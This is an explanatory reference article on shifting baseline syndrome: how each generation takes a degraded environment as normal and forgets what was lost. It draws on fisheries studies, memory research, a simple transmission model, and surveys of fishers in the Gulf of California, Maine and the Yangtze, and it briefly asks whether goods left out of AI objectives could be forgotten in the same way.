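# Shifting baselines and generational amnesia: how lost goods are forgotten

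## What a shifting baseline is and where the idea came from

Shifting baseline syndrome is a change, from one generation to the next, in what people accept as the normal state of something that is itself changing. In the usual example, a fishery or forest declines over a century, nobody lives through the whole decline, and each generation takes the state it first knew as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named the syndrome in 1995 in a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*.

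In his essay, Pauly tells the story of a colleague's grandfather, who set nets for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, the stretch of sea between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in the nets, which annoyed him because nobody would buy them at the time. By the 1990s bluefin had nearly disappeared from those waters. Someone comparing 1995 with 1985 would have noticed little change, because hardly any tuna were left by 1985, while a comparison with 1925 would have shown the loss of a fish once common enough to be a nuisance.

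A baseline is the past or supposedly normal state against which a person or institution judges change. Every judgment of loss or recovery needs one. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) point out that whoever sets a baseline also decides when the features of an environment start to matter, and can leave the impression that whatever came earlier does not. They accept that choosing a starting point in this way is often necessary for practical reasons. In their account, it becomes a syndrome when people habitually base the starting point on their own experience or that of their immediate predecessors, and so set it in the wrong place.

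### Pauly's argument

In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about “shifting baselines syndrome”* (2017), Pauly recalled that the essay began when an editor at *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* needed anything that would fill a page another author had failed to deliver. Pauly wrote down what was on his mind.

The argument is about fisheries scientists, not the public. Scientists take the size and species mix of the stocks at the start of their careers as the reference point and judge later changes against it. The stocks decline over their careers, and the next generation takes the smaller stocks as its own reference point. As a result, scientists underestimate the damage from overfishing, because they start measuring after much of it has happened, and they set rebuilding targets too low.

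The error grows with each generation. Suppose a stock stands at 100 when the first generation of scientists starts work, and loses 30 per cent over each working life. The first generation retires with 70 left, the second with 49 and the third with about 34. Each generation reports a loss of 30 per cent over its own career, but the total loss is about 66 per cent. If the third generation persuades a government to restore the stock to what it was when they were young, the target will be 49, less than half the starting level. More generally, if a fraction *d* disappears in each of *n* generations, the total loss is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ, but each generation reports a loss of only *d*.

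In this example, each generation counts and remembers its own part of the decline accurately, but knowledge of past conditions fails to pass from older to younger people. The argument depends on this failure of transmission, because a young scientist who knew and trusted the old figures would have no reason to start from 49.

Pauly did not survey fisheries scientists' beliefs, so the essay is best read as a practitioner's diagnosis. Government baselines do show that the error he described can occur. In the conversation that Oceana published, the environmental writer George Monbiot complained that North Sea stocks are judged against a 1970 baseline and found to be nearly back to their natural condition, although mechanized fleets had already fished that sea for a century by 1970. Pauly made the same complaint about the United States, where the law requires stocks to be rebuilt and managers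 usually aim for the levels of the 1980s, when some stocks had already collapsed. These official baselines differ from a scientist's private sense of what is normal, because an agency that writes a date into its rules can keep a low baseline in force whatever its staff remember.

The word "anecdotes" in the essay's title refers to Pauly's second complaint, that fisheries science had no method for using old accounts of what the sea once held. Astronomers use star positions and eclipse dates from Sumerian and Chinese documents, but fisheries scientists tend to set aside as stories any old reports of fish larger than those caught today, or of an abundance that does not fit the present. The grandfather's tuna are an example, since catch statistics would not have recorded fish that nobody landed or sold. If the analysis can start only where the statistics start, the first year of statistics becomes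 the baseline by default.

Statistics can also make a decline look smaller than it is. In 2017 Pauly described what he called "presentist bias" in the global catch figures of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. The organization fills in missing catches for recent years but not for earlier ones. This makes past catches look too low, so a falling catch can appear steady.

People do have good reasons to set anecdotes aside. A fisherman may remember one enormous haul and forget a hundred ordinary ones. Alleway and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Pauly, warn that researchers too readily assume that recall is equally reliable across individuals, cultures and generations. Old accounts should therefore be checked, but leaving them out altogether amounts to assuming that nothing important happened before the figures began.

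Some managers have since checked their baselines against historical evidence. For snapper off eastern Australia, researchers reconstructed catches and fishing effort for up to 60 years before the period covered by the official assessment, and managers moved the start of their model back. In southern Australia, historical research showed that people had forgotten once-extensive oyster reefs, and governments then paid to restore some. Alleway and colleagues, who report both cases, count 1,560 citations of Pauly's one-page paper by March 2023, but conclude that researchers have still not widely adopted information from the past.

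Pauly showed that a baseline can be too recent, but not how far back it should go, and he and Monbiot disagreed about this. Pauly's own reconstruction of world catches goes back to 1950. As a goal that politicians might accept, he favoured something like the seas of about 1880, when the first trawlers to burn fossil fuel began working around England. Monbiot pointed to the still greater abundance that the first Europeans found off North America. Pauly granted that any date would be arbitrary.

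An earlier baseline can also be misleading. Colonial governments used the picture of a "pristine" landscape, untouched by people, to justify taking land from the Indigenous communities who had looked after it for thousands of years. Alleway and colleagues list this as one of the ways people have weaponized baselines. Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (2012), in *Past Imperfect*, observe that no one could recreate a past ecosystem exactly, because climate and environment are always changing. People can use a baseline to see what they have lost without treating it as the state they ought to restore.

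### Who said what first

Several people have a claim to the idea, and the claims are easier to settle once one asks what each person said.

The oldest account comes from H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official. In 1903 he reported on fishers who had been asked whether the supply of Murray cod, a large river fish, was the same as before or falling off. Their opinions changed gradually and evenly from the younger fishers to the older. Alleway and colleagues present this as an early mention of "drifting" baselines, which is a little generous, because the passage they quote describes a drift in the supply of cod. Dannevig had noticed that age shapes what people report about a decline, but he took the pattern as evidence about the fish and did not warn that the younger men's view would become the standard.

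The evidence is weak for a second claim, found in popular accounts, that the concept comes from *Design with Nature*, the 1969 manifesto of the landscape architect Ian McHarg. According to Tom Turner's summary in *Landscape architecture, Ian McHarg and green environmental ethics*, the relevant chapter contrasts the rich American landscape before people arrived with the ugly cities that European settlers built, and blames the settlers' religious beliefs for the damage. This compares the past with the present and explains the difference by people's values, but the summary doesn't mention the defining feature of a shifting baseline, a standard that falls step by step as generations replace one another.

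The naturalist and writer Robert Michael Pyle came much closer to the idea with his phrase "extinction of experience", the progressive loss of direct contact between people and nature, which is said to lead to a loss of knowledge and concern. The Nature of Cities' *Extinction of Experience* dates the phrase to 1975, but Pyle's own dating is preferable, and in *Nature matrix* (2003) he cites his writings of 1978 and 1993 for it. There he describes how people whose neighbourhoods lose their common plants and animals grow "increasingly inured to their absence", care less, do less, and so allow further losses. Growing used to an absence is very close to a falling baseline, but Pyle's main concern was contact and affection, and the cycle he described can occur within a single life as well as between generations.

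The remaining claim comes from developmental psychology. In the same year as Pauly's essay, Kahn and Friedman (1995), in *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, published interviews with 72 schoolchildren in Houston. Kahn (2015), in *Environmental Amnesia*, recalls their surprise that two-thirds of the children knew about air and water pollution, but only one-third thought that Houston, a heavily polluted city, had any. He attributed this to the children having little experience of anywhere cleaner to compare Houston with. From that explanation he developed the idea of environmental generational amnesia, in which each generation takes the environment of its childhood as normal, however degraded it is. The name was in print by 2002, when Kahn, in *Children’s Affiliations with Nature*, called the amnesia possibly one of the most pressing unrecognized problems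 of the age.

A fair division of credit would give Pauly both the term and the mechanism, and Kahn a separate version that begins in childhood. Mongabay's *Researchers interview villagers in Yorkshire to prove the unreliability of people’s perception* (2009) credits Pauly only with the term and attributes the theory to the research with children. But the Houston interviews covered one group of children at one time, and Kahn interpreted them as evidence of a decline across generations. Pauly's one-page paper describes the whole generational sequence and its consequences for targets and estimates of loss. Pyle had earlier described how loss and indifference reinforce each other.

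Kahn insists that the two 1995 ideas differ, and the difference affects what might be done. Pauly's scientists form their baseline as adults, at the start of their careers, and better historical records could in principle correct it. Kahn (2026), in *Reflections on: The Importance of Children Interacting with Big Nature*, holds that a baseline formed in early childhood is deeper and that historical records are much less likely to shift it. If so, telling people about the past will not do much good. A study of what children believe about their city cannot establish this unless it also tests how they respond to being corrected.

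### Loss, standards and concern

People discussing shifting baselines often conflate three things: the world getting worse, people's standards falling, and people ceasing to care. Any of these can happen without the others, and each requires different evidence.

Proof that a fish stock has shrunk, however dramatically, is not proof of shifting baseline syndrome, which also requires people to lose track of how much has been lost. If everyone on the coast knows exactly how much has gone, there is a loss but no shifting baseline.

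The standard is something people hold, and the literature describes it in two ways. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, define the syndrome as a decline in the environmental conditions that people accept as the norm. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* defines it as misperceiving how far nature has degraded or improved, and treats lower expectations as a possible consequence. A young angler may believe that the river never held salmon, which is a mistake about the past. Another may know that it once did and still find a river without salmon acceptable. Learning the river's history might help the first angler, but the second already knows it.

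Knowing about a loss is different from caring about it. The Houston children said that pollution was wrong and that it bothered them, but most did not believe their own city had any. They were concerned despite having a low baseline. Someone else could know the history of the cod fishery in detail and not mind. Pyle links knowledge to concern when remarking that people who don't know "don't even care". This may often be true, but it is a causal claim that needs its own evidence, and a survey in which younger people name a lower baseline than their elders does not provide it.

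### The question about AI

An AI objective is whatever people train or instruct an AI system to bring about, such as a high score, good ratings from users, or conformity with written principles. An omitted good is something of value that the objective does not mention or measure. Suppose that schools hand most of their teaching to software whose objective is exam marks, and that unhurried talk between teacher and pupil, which no exam measures, dwindles as a result. The first parents will notice and can ask for it back, but their great-grandchildren may not know that it was ever part of going to school. Developers can fix a flawed objective when people complain about what it leaves out, but someone has to know what to complain about. If an AI system's pursuit of its objective slowly drives out an omitted good, would people still know, after a few generations, to ask for it? Most of the evidence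 on this question concerns fish, birds and dirty air, and how much of it applies to classrooms still has to be settled.

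## How a loss passes out of memory, and what would prove it

A baseline falls in the way Pauly described only if young people judge the world by what they first saw of it and their elders fail to correct them. Psychologists, economists and historians have each studied part of this process, mostly while investigating other questions, so much of the evidence for it comes from research on noise, injury, pollution and floods.

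### How a standard forms and moves

People tend to regard the condition in which they first met a place as normal. Kahn puts that first meeting in childhood, and Pauly puts it at the start of a career. The economists Schumacher and Zou (2007) describe the childhood version in *Pollution perception*. People born into a polluted world grow up regarding the pollution as part of life, so they may notice only what is added during their own lifetimes.

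Soga and Gaston's 2018 review, *Shifting baseline syndrome*, gives an example from the pine forests of north-central Arizona, which have grown much denser over a century because people kept fire out of them. Ostergren, Abrams and Lowe asked residents about thinning and burning the forests to make them more open again, and found that people living near the forests were less likely to agree. They inferred that these residents had grown used to dense forest and had difficulty seeing a heavily thinned one as healthy. That may be right, but people who live beside a forest also have more reason to worry about smoke, which could explain the difference.

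A person's standard can also keep changing after childhood. The psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus, such as a sound, against an adaptation level, the level that past exposure has taught them to find neutral. In a simplified form, the felt strength of the stimulus is *H* = *P* − *X*, where *P* is its actual strength and *X* is the adaptation level. If a street measures 65 on some scale of noise, a person used to 50 will feel an excess of 15, and a person used to 65 will feel none. Schumacher and Zou cite a study by Wohlwill and Kohn that fits this pattern, in which migrants from the countryside found a city noisier than migrants from metropolitan areas did.

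The evidence for adaptation is broad, but much of it concerns how people feel rather than what they take to be normal. Schumacher and Zou mention surveys in which people who had lost a limb or another part of the body reported being only marginally less happy than average. These people had not forgotten what they had lost. Schumacher and Zou also quote the economist Amartya Sen on people in long deprivation who "cut down personal desires". Preferences formed this way, by adjusting to what is available, are called adaptive preferences. People can stop wanting what they cannot have and still remember better times perfectly.

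The pace of a loss also seems to matter. Schumacher and Zou mention other studies in which people did not adapt to progressive diseases, and suggest that the diseases worsened faster than patients could adjust. If so, people adapt most easily to slow losses.

All these studies followed adaptation within a single lifetime. Schumacher and Zou argue that adaptation between generations must be much stronger, because a new generation has no earlier experience of its own to compare with the present. This would follow if young people learned nothing about the past from their elders.

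### Why the old often fail to correct the young

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, suggest several reasons why memories fail to pass from one generation to the next. By the time older people describe an event, their own memory of it may have weakened. The researchers cite work showing that even recollections of the September 11, 2001 attacks became inconsistent within a year. Younger people may find the warnings ridiculous or take no interest in them. People who only hear about an event also do not feel the emotion that fixed it in the minds of those who lived through it.

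A loss can also be forgotten because its witnesses die. The Egyptologist Assmann (2008), in *Communicative and Cultural Memory*, separates what people pass on in everyday conversation from what a society preserves in texts, rituals and monuments. Memories passed on in conversation normally reach back no more than about eighty years, the span of three generations who can talk to one another. The anthropologist Jan Vansina, who worked with oral societies in Africa, found that people knew a lot about this recent period and about the origin of the world and the early history of the tribe, but almost nothing about the time between. Vansina called this missing stretch the "floating gap" because it moves forward with each generation.

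People can carry exact information across that gap if they go to enough trouble. Assmann reports that in traditional Rwanda, specialists memorized the scripts of eighteen royal rituals and could be put to death for an error. Nobody has made a comparable effort to remember how many tuna were in the Kattegat.

Floods can be used to measure how long a warning lasts, because an extreme flood may return only after everyone who saw the last one has died. Fanta and colleagues examined 1,293 Czech settlements founded around the time of seven great floods between 1118 and 1845. They measured each settlement's height above the nearest watercourse, and compared settlements founded in the 25 years before a flood with those founded in successive 25-year periods after it. In the first period after a flood, people settled on higher ground. In the second, they returned to roughly the same heights as before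 the flood, and these did not change significantly in the third and fourth. Fanta and colleagues conclude that caution depends on living witnesses, and they call the idea that knowledge passes from generation to generation "a myth".

Their data do not support so strong a conclusion, because they had records of where people built but no direct evidence of what people remembered. As they acknowledge, founders who knew about the last flood might still have chosen the riverside, since they needed water every day and expected a disaster perhaps once in a century. In later centuries, population growth also pushed people onto risky land. In the basin of the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague, the settlements founded after floods were instead built higher and higher over the centuries, which may mean that people passed on some of what they learned. But this could also be because later founders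 more often settled in hilly country.

Caution also seems to have faded while many witnesses were still alive, since a child who saw a flood at the age of ten would be only 35 when the first period ended. People may be able to hear about an event from a witness for eighty years, but it may stop influencing their decisions much sooner. *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, which fits a model of flood risk to evidence from Dresden, also gives a short span. It estimates that the population's awareness has a half-life of 17 years, compared with 7 to 10 years in earlier literature. In the model, awareness had fallen almost to zero by 2002, when the first flood in more than half a century came.

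Physical reminders may help keep a disaster in memory. According to *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343*, only one of the 16 floods of those two years, the Magdalena Flood, stayed in public memory. The paper suggests this is because local authorities and communities in German areas put up flood marks and plaques on well-known buildings, whereas nobody in Prague put up any for the Candlemas Flood. Written accounts may do less, since Fanta and colleagues conclude that chronicles and documents did not affect how ordinary communities behaved.

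### Soga and Gaston's loops

In their 2018 review, Soga and Gaston combine several of these mechanisms into a cycle. They treat a worsening environment as a condition for the syndrome, not a cause, since people could in principle watch a decline and keep an accurate account of it. They name three things that prevent people from keeping such an account.

They call the lack of historical data the fundamental cause. Most European wildlife monitoring schemes began late in the twentieth century, when human pressure on nature had already passed half its present level. Without older data, people have to rely largely on their own experience, which is shrinking as they, and especially children, spend less time in contact with nature. Fewer people can also identify the plants and animals around them, and someone who cannot tell two bird species apart is unlikely to notice when one disappears.

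In their account, a lower baseline then has three consequences, and each can make the next decline more likely:

- People tolerate more damage, because they measure it from a lower starting point, and so they have less motive to prevent further damage.
- People expect less of a healthy environment, which affects the decisions they make about protecting and restoring it.
- Officials set targets too low, meet them, and become complacent. On the Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea where people had been leaving their mark since before the sixteenth century, planners used only present-day data to set targets for a protected area.

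As the environment gets worse, the following generation starts from a lower point and the cycle repeats.

Each step is plausible, but Soga and Gaston say that very little is known about how strong these loops are or how they interact. They also knew of no quantitative analysis of the syndrome's effect on conservation policy. To demonstrate one of the loops, researchers would have to follow a place long enough to see baselines fall, then protective effort decline, then the environment deteriorate, and then the next generation's baselines fall. A loop can break at any of these points. For example, residents may defend a river because they swim in it, whatever they believe it used to contain.

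Soga and Gaston do not list older people's failure to inform younger ones as a separate cause. They mention passing on knowledge among their remedies, under education, alongside restoring nature, collecting more data and bringing people back into contact with wildlife. This omission makes the first cause look more decisive than it may be. They concede that even very good evidence has not always convinced people of historical trends, so better data will help only if people believe it.

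Soga and Gaston note that baselines can also shift when the environment improves. A lifting baseline is an upward shift in what people count as normal, as when a species recovers and young people grow up expecting to see it.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on transmission and on records. The model below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let *x*(*g*) be the true state of some good in the time of generation *g*, and let *B*(*g*) be that generation's baseline. Each generation forms its baseline as a weighted average of its own experience, its elders' baseline, and records of the original state:

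*B*(*g*) = (1 − *t* − *a*) *x*(*g*) + *t* *B*(*g* − 1) + *a* *x*(0)

Here *t* is the weight people give to what their elders tell them, *a* is the weight they give to records, and 1 − *t* − *a* is the weight they give to what they see for themselves. If both *t* and *a* are zero, each generation takes only what it sees for itself as its baseline, as Pauly's young scientists did.

Suppose a good worth 100 disappears after generation 0, so *x*(*g*) is zero from then on. If people ignore records, the baseline is *B*(*g*) = 100*t*ᵍ, because each generation keeps only the fraction *t* of what the last one believed.

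| Generation | *t* = 0.5, *a* = 0 | *t* = 0.9, *a* = 0 | *t* = 0.5, *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 81 | 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 72.9 | 30 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 65.6 | 25 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 43.0 | 20.3 |
| 22 | almost 0 | 9.8 | 20.0 |

If people give their elders' accounts half the weight, the baseline falls below 10 in the fourth generation, or after about a century if a generation lasts 25 years. If they give them nine-tenths of the weight, this takes until the twenty-second generation, or about 550 years. The baseline still heads towards zero, because each retelling loses something that is never restored.

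Records change where the baseline ends up. It settles at 100*a*/(1 − *t*), which is 100 times the weight on records divided by the combined weight on records and personal experience. With *t* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.1, people give records a weight of 0.1 and personal experience a weight of 0.4. Records make up a fifth of that combined weight, so the baseline settles at 20, a fifth of its original level.

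Elders' accounts affect how long the fall takes. If *t* rises to 0.9 and the other two weights shrink in proportion, to 0.02 and 0.08, the baseline still ends at 20, but it takes about 26 generations to reach 25 instead of four. So in this model, talk between generations delays the forgetting, but only a source that each generation can consult afresh limits how far the baseline falls.

The model can also describe a slow decline. The fish stock that loses 30 per cent in each working life stands at 100, 70 and 49 when three successive generations of scientists start work. With no transmission, the third generation's baseline is 49. It rises to 67 with *t* = 0.5, and to about 74 if records also have a weight of 0.1. Even fairly weak transmission would have led these scientists to set a noticeably higher target.

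The model is crude in several ways. Real generations overlap, so grandparents can speak to their grandchildren directly, and Assmann's account suggests that the weight of spoken testimony drops sharply after about eighty years instead of staying constant. Older people may exaggerate, which would push the baseline above the true level. Records help only if somebody made them before the loss, and *a* measures how much people believe and use them, which may be very little even when many records exist. The model also leaves out people who lived through the loss and then forgot it.

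A baseline of 20 is also an average. Everyone might have a faint idea that something used to be there, or one person in five might know the whole story, in which case those who know could organize and ask for the good back. The model also takes the state of the world as given, whereas in Soga and Gaston's loops a lower baseline would weaken protection and so reduce the next value of *x*.

Schumacher and Zou used Helson's idea to build a formal model of a related process. In their model economy, each person lives for two periods. The young divide their wages between saving for old age and cleaning up pollution. The old enjoy what they saved and suffer from perceived pollution, *H* = *P* − *hP*₀, where *P* is the present level, *P*₀ is the level a generation earlier, and *h* measures how fully people have adapted to that earlier level. If pollution rises from 100 to 110, people with *h* = 0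 feel the whole 110, people with *h* = 0.5 feel 60, and people with *h* = 1 feel only the increase of 10.

More adaptation can raise or lower pollution in the model, depending on the assumptions. It can raise pollution because people who feel less concerned consume more and clean up less. It can also lower pollution in the long run, because people feel the changes so strongly that they spend much more on cleaning up. The model can also produce cycles. A generation that has adapted to pollution neglects it and grows richer, until the rise in pollution becomes bad enough for people to pay for a clean-up. Their successors experience little pollution and begin to neglect it again.

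These results count against the assumption that falling standards must lead to steady decline, but two features of the model limit how widely the results apply. Schumacher and Zou assume that people can reverse the damage, which is impossible for an extinct species. They also leave out elders' accounts and records, so each generation knows only the level it was born into. Their model therefore covers adaptation but not transmission, where the gap remains. According to *Evolution and sustainability* (2024), nobody had yet formalized shifting baselines as a process of cultural evolution, the field that studies how socially transmitted information changes over time.

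### What would count as proof

A plausible mechanism does not show that the syndrome has occurred in a particular place. *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) proposed a two-part test: the environment must have changed, and the changes people report must agree with independent data.

Both conditions rule out real mistakes. If a bird has always been scarce, young villagers who call it scarce have forgotten nothing. And if old fishermen describe a decline that the catch records contradict, the young men who noticed no decline may be right. Interviews alone therefore cannot establish the syndrome, however consistent the answers are.

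Where both conditions hold, Papworth and colleagues distinguish two forms of amnesia. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn of past conditions that older people remember. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change come to believe that things were always as they are now. Other combinations of data and reports need a different explanation.

| Independent data | What people report | Diagnosis |
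|---|---|---|
| Real change | Older or more experienced people describe it correctly, and younger people do not know of it | Generational amnesia |
| Real change | People who lived through it believe that conditions were always as they are now | Personal amnesia |
| Real change | People never noticed it happening | Change blindness |
| No change, or a different one | People remember a change that the data contradict | Memory illusion |
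| No change | People report no change | Accurate static perception |

An example of generational amnesia comes from Arraial do Cabo in Brazil. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that 73 per cent of the older fishers who worked with beach nets recognized one species of shark as overexploited, while beginners believed it was naturally rare there. If the older fishers are right, the beginners have mistaken a scarcity caused by fishing for a natural one.

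The Chinese city of Harbin may be a case of personal amnesia. The number of fish species in its river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then recovered to 64 by 2020. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* compares local people's answers with official figures like these. Some residents who had been there before the recovery said only that things had improved, which the researchers class as personal amnesia. The label fits only loosely, because these residents had lost sight of the decline but did not think the river had always been as it is now.

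The same research includes an apparent case of change blindness. A 28-year-old bank clerk had commuted to high school in the district while developers turned it from countryside into a new town. She remembered the tower blocks going up outside the classroom window but had not noticed any change in the natural surroundings. Psychologists have produced similar failures in the laboratory.

Someone who never noticed a change and someone who noticed it and later forgot may give an interviewer the same answer. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what each person thought at the time, perhaps from a diary or an earlier interview, but most researchers arrive decades too late to find out.

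Memory illusions can be ordinary. In Harbin, 48 per cent of respondents picked the wrong years for the start of a wetland's restoration. A wrong date can make a decline look like a recovery if it places the low point before someone's memories instead of after them.

Suppose a woman says that her village has as many rooks as it had when she was a girl, and yearly counts show that she is right. This is accurate static perception, but a researcher who expected a decline and had no counts to check could easily mistake it for personal amnesia.

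### Why one survey is not enough

In their 2024 synthesis of 73 case studies, Soga and Gaston found that younger people tend to hold lower baselines than older people. Shifting baseline syndrome predicts this difference, but other explanations also predict it and can apply even when both of Papworth's conditions hold.

A person's answer may depend on age, on cohort (when the person was born, and so what the world was like in his or her youth), and on period (what was happening at the time of the survey). Age is the Year of the survey minus the year of birth. Everyone aged 70 in a 2009 survey was therefore born in about 1939, and no statistical method can separate the effect of being 70 from the effect of being born in 1939 using those answers alone.

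The syndrome is a claim about cohorts. It implies that people who are 25 today will still name a low baseline when they are 70, because they never saw the earlier abundance. If people instead grow fonder of the past as they age, or if the young have not yet learned what their elders know, today's young will name higher baselines later on, and nothing will have passed out of memory. There could also be a period effect. For example, if a popular television series about vanished birds had just ended, everyone might name a higher baseline than they would have a year earlier. A single survey can't show such a change because it has no earlier year to compare.

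A study of air pollution in St Louis in 1963 shows how easily these explanations get confused. Schumacher and Zou cite its finding that age was the most decisive influence on people's attitudes to dirty air, and they suggest that people probably get used to pollution over time, which is an age effect. But if the air was dirtier when the older residents were children, a cohort effect would produce the same result.

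Repeating the survey years later shows whether a cohort's answers change as its members age. Researchers still need a further assumption, or a further fact about each person, to separate the effects of age, cohort and period, because any two of these determine the third. Places where nature has recovered can help. If baselines come from early experience, young people there should have higher baselines than their elders did at the same age, whereas if the cause is simple nostalgia, old people should praise the past as warmly as ever.

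It is also useful to record when each person first knew the place. The Harbin researchers did so, and among 1,014 respondents, those who had known the area longer answered more questions about its past and present correctly. Age made no significant difference. One 60-year-old man had only recently moved in and said he did not know much about the place yet. A survey that recorded only his age would have treated him as a witness to the area's past.

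## Interviews with fishers and hunters about what has gone

In one of the first attempts to measure shifting baseline syndrome, published in 2005, researchers interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Fish populations there had fallen steeply over the previous 60 years. Compared with young fishers, old fishers named five times as many once-abundant species that were now depleted, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. On their best day of fishing, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

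Papworth and colleagues, who proposed the two-part test for the syndrome, objected that these answers show a difference in experience more clearly than a difference in belief. An old fisher who names a ruined reef probably watched it decline. A young fisher who leaves it out may never have worked there, but may still have heard from a parent that it used to be good. Someone who has fished for fifty years has also had more chances to be lucky, so their best day would probably beat a beginner's even if the sea had never changed. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a 25-fold gap, but the gap is evidence about the fish and only weak evidence about what young people believe.

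Few of the young fishers in the Gulf realized that large species had once been common or that sites close to shore had once been productive, although people who remembered both were still alive.

### Different catches or different beliefs

Interviews with 214 fishers in Arraial do Cabo, the Brazilian village where beginners took an overfished shark to be naturally rare, showed a similar pattern. According to *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, line fishers with more than 30 years' experience named 10.5 overexploited species on average, and those with less than 16 years' experience named two. The experienced group also named six species that fishers used to throw back and now keep, while the beginners named fewer than two. The question about discarded species comes closer to measuring what fishers believe about the past,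 because beginners can learn only from other people that fishers used to throw these species back.

Of the 214 fishers, 177 recognized that fish had become scarcer, so even if the other 37 were all beginners, at least nearly half of the 70 beginners must have known about the decline. Many of them seem to have known that there used to be more fish without being able to say much about which fish, or where. The researchers found some of their respondents by asking fishers to recommend others, which may have led them to older people with a reputation for knowing about the past.

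Interviewers can get a better sense of what people believe about the past by asking everyone about change since the same date. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports interviews in which older fishers tended to recognize a greater relative decrease in abundance since 1970 than younger fishers did. Fishers too young to remember 1970 had to rely on what others told them, so the difference suggests that knowledge of earlier abundance was not fully passed on.

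Older and younger hunters in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, however, did not differ in how much decline they reported. Perhaps the animals had declined recently enough for everyone to have seen it, or the older hunters had told the younger ones. The older hunters' own memories may also have drifted towards the present, which would be personal amnesia. The agreement fits all three explanations, but it counts against any general rule that older people report a bigger loss than younger people.

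McClenachan and Neal (2023), in *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, asked 23 lobster fishers in Maine when the coastal waters of the Gulf of Maine had been "natural". The answers ranged from the year 1500 to the present, but the median was 11 years before the person had started fishing. Pauly's account would predict a date at the start of the career. These fishers therefore knew something about the time before they started, but typically only about a decade of it, in a region where people have fished for cod for centuries.

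Cod stocks in the Gulf crashed in the early 1990s. Fishers who believed that the Gulf in its natural state held more cod than it does today had started fishing in 1982 on average, while those who believed it held the same amount had started in 2004 on average. Only a handful of people gave the second answer, so the comparison is fragile. One fisher who had started in 2013 told the interviewers, "I have never seen a codfish."

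McClenachan and Neal also asked the fishers what they would like the Gulf to contain in future, which few other researchers in this field have done. The table gives the percentage who believed each animal used to be more abundant and the percentage who wanted more of it.

| Animal | Believed there used to be more | Wanted more in future |
|---|---|---|
| Herring | 90 | 94 |
| Cod | 82 | 86 |
| Halibut | 42 | 56 |
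| Whales | 32 | 20 |
| Alewives | 31 | 87 |
| Lobster | 0 | 13 |

For herring, cod, halibut and whales, fishers' support for bringing a species back roughly matched their belief that it had once been more abundant. Halibut were abundant along this coast in the nineteenth century, but more than half of the fishers did not believe there had ever been more than there are now, and support for bringing them back was weak.

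The alewife, a fish that swims up rivers to breed, is an exception. Dams cut off many of its runs long ago, but fewer than a third of the fishers thought it had once been more common. Yet 87 per cent wanted more alewives, because lobster fishers use them as bait. People who have a use for something can want more of it without knowing that it has declined.

Fishers' interests may also have influenced their answers about whales. At the time, a lawsuit alleged that lobster gear threatened the endangered right whale, so fishers had a reason to believe that whales had never come close to shore. Fishers also had reasons other than a low baseline for not asking for a good back. Some who remembered plentiful cod had mixed feelings about its return, because cod eat lobsters and they doubted that they would get permits to catch cod.

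### The dolphin and the paddlefish

Some fishers on the Yangtze had never heard of animals that once lived in the river, whereas a young lobster fisher who has never seen a cod still knows that the fish exists. In 2008 the zoologist Samuel Turvey and a team interviewed 599 fishers, aged 22 to 90, in 27 communities along 1,700 kilometres of the Yangtze and around two adjoining lakes. They mainly wanted to know whether any baiji, a dolphin found only in the Yangtze, might still be alive, since a survey of its whole range had found none in late 2006. They also asked about the Yangtze paddlefish, probably the largest freshwater fish in the world, which may have grown to seven metres.

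Both animals had been well known. Fishers had regarded the baiji as almost sacred and believed that killing one brought bad luck. Riverside markets sold paddlefish, and fishers caught about 25 tonnes a year in the 1970s. Both species declined rapidly from the 1980s.

The interviewers showed each fisher photographs, gave the local names and described the animals, so anyone who still had no idea what they meant had done more than forget a word. Turvey, Barrett and colleagues (2010), in *Rapidly shifting baselines in Yangtze fishing communities*, first published the survey, and Turvey, in *Cultural Memory of Recent Extinctions*, gives these percentages of fishers who had never heard of each animal:

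| Fishers | Had not heard of the baiji | Had not heard of the paddlefish |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 33.8 |
| Began fishing from the 1980s on | 15.6 | 56.8 |
| Began fishing from the 1990s on | 19.2 | 67.0 |

The groups are nested, so fishers who started in the 1990s also count towards the figure for the 1980s onwards, and everyone counts towards the first row. The table therefore understates the contrast between generations. The later starters push up the 56.8 per cent figure, so fishers who began during the 1980s must have known the paddlefish better than it suggests.

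This is the measured case that comes closest to people wholly forgetting a good, rather than underestimating how much of it there used to be. But only some of the fishers had forgotten the paddlefish. Two-thirds of them still knew of it, as did a third of those who had started fishing most recently. In Mongabay's *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten*, Turvey described old fishermen explaining how to catch paddlefish on long-lines while a man of 30 or 40 sitting a couple of metres away had no idea what they were talking about.

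So people could forget a species while others who remembered it were still alive. Assmann estimates that conversation can carry a memory for about eighty years, but older fishers on the Yangtze often seem not to have told younger ones what they remembered. One reason may be that they saw little future in fishing. More than 90 per cent of the fishers in the survey did not want their children to take it up, and someone who feels that way has little reason to teach the young how to catch a fish that is no longer there.

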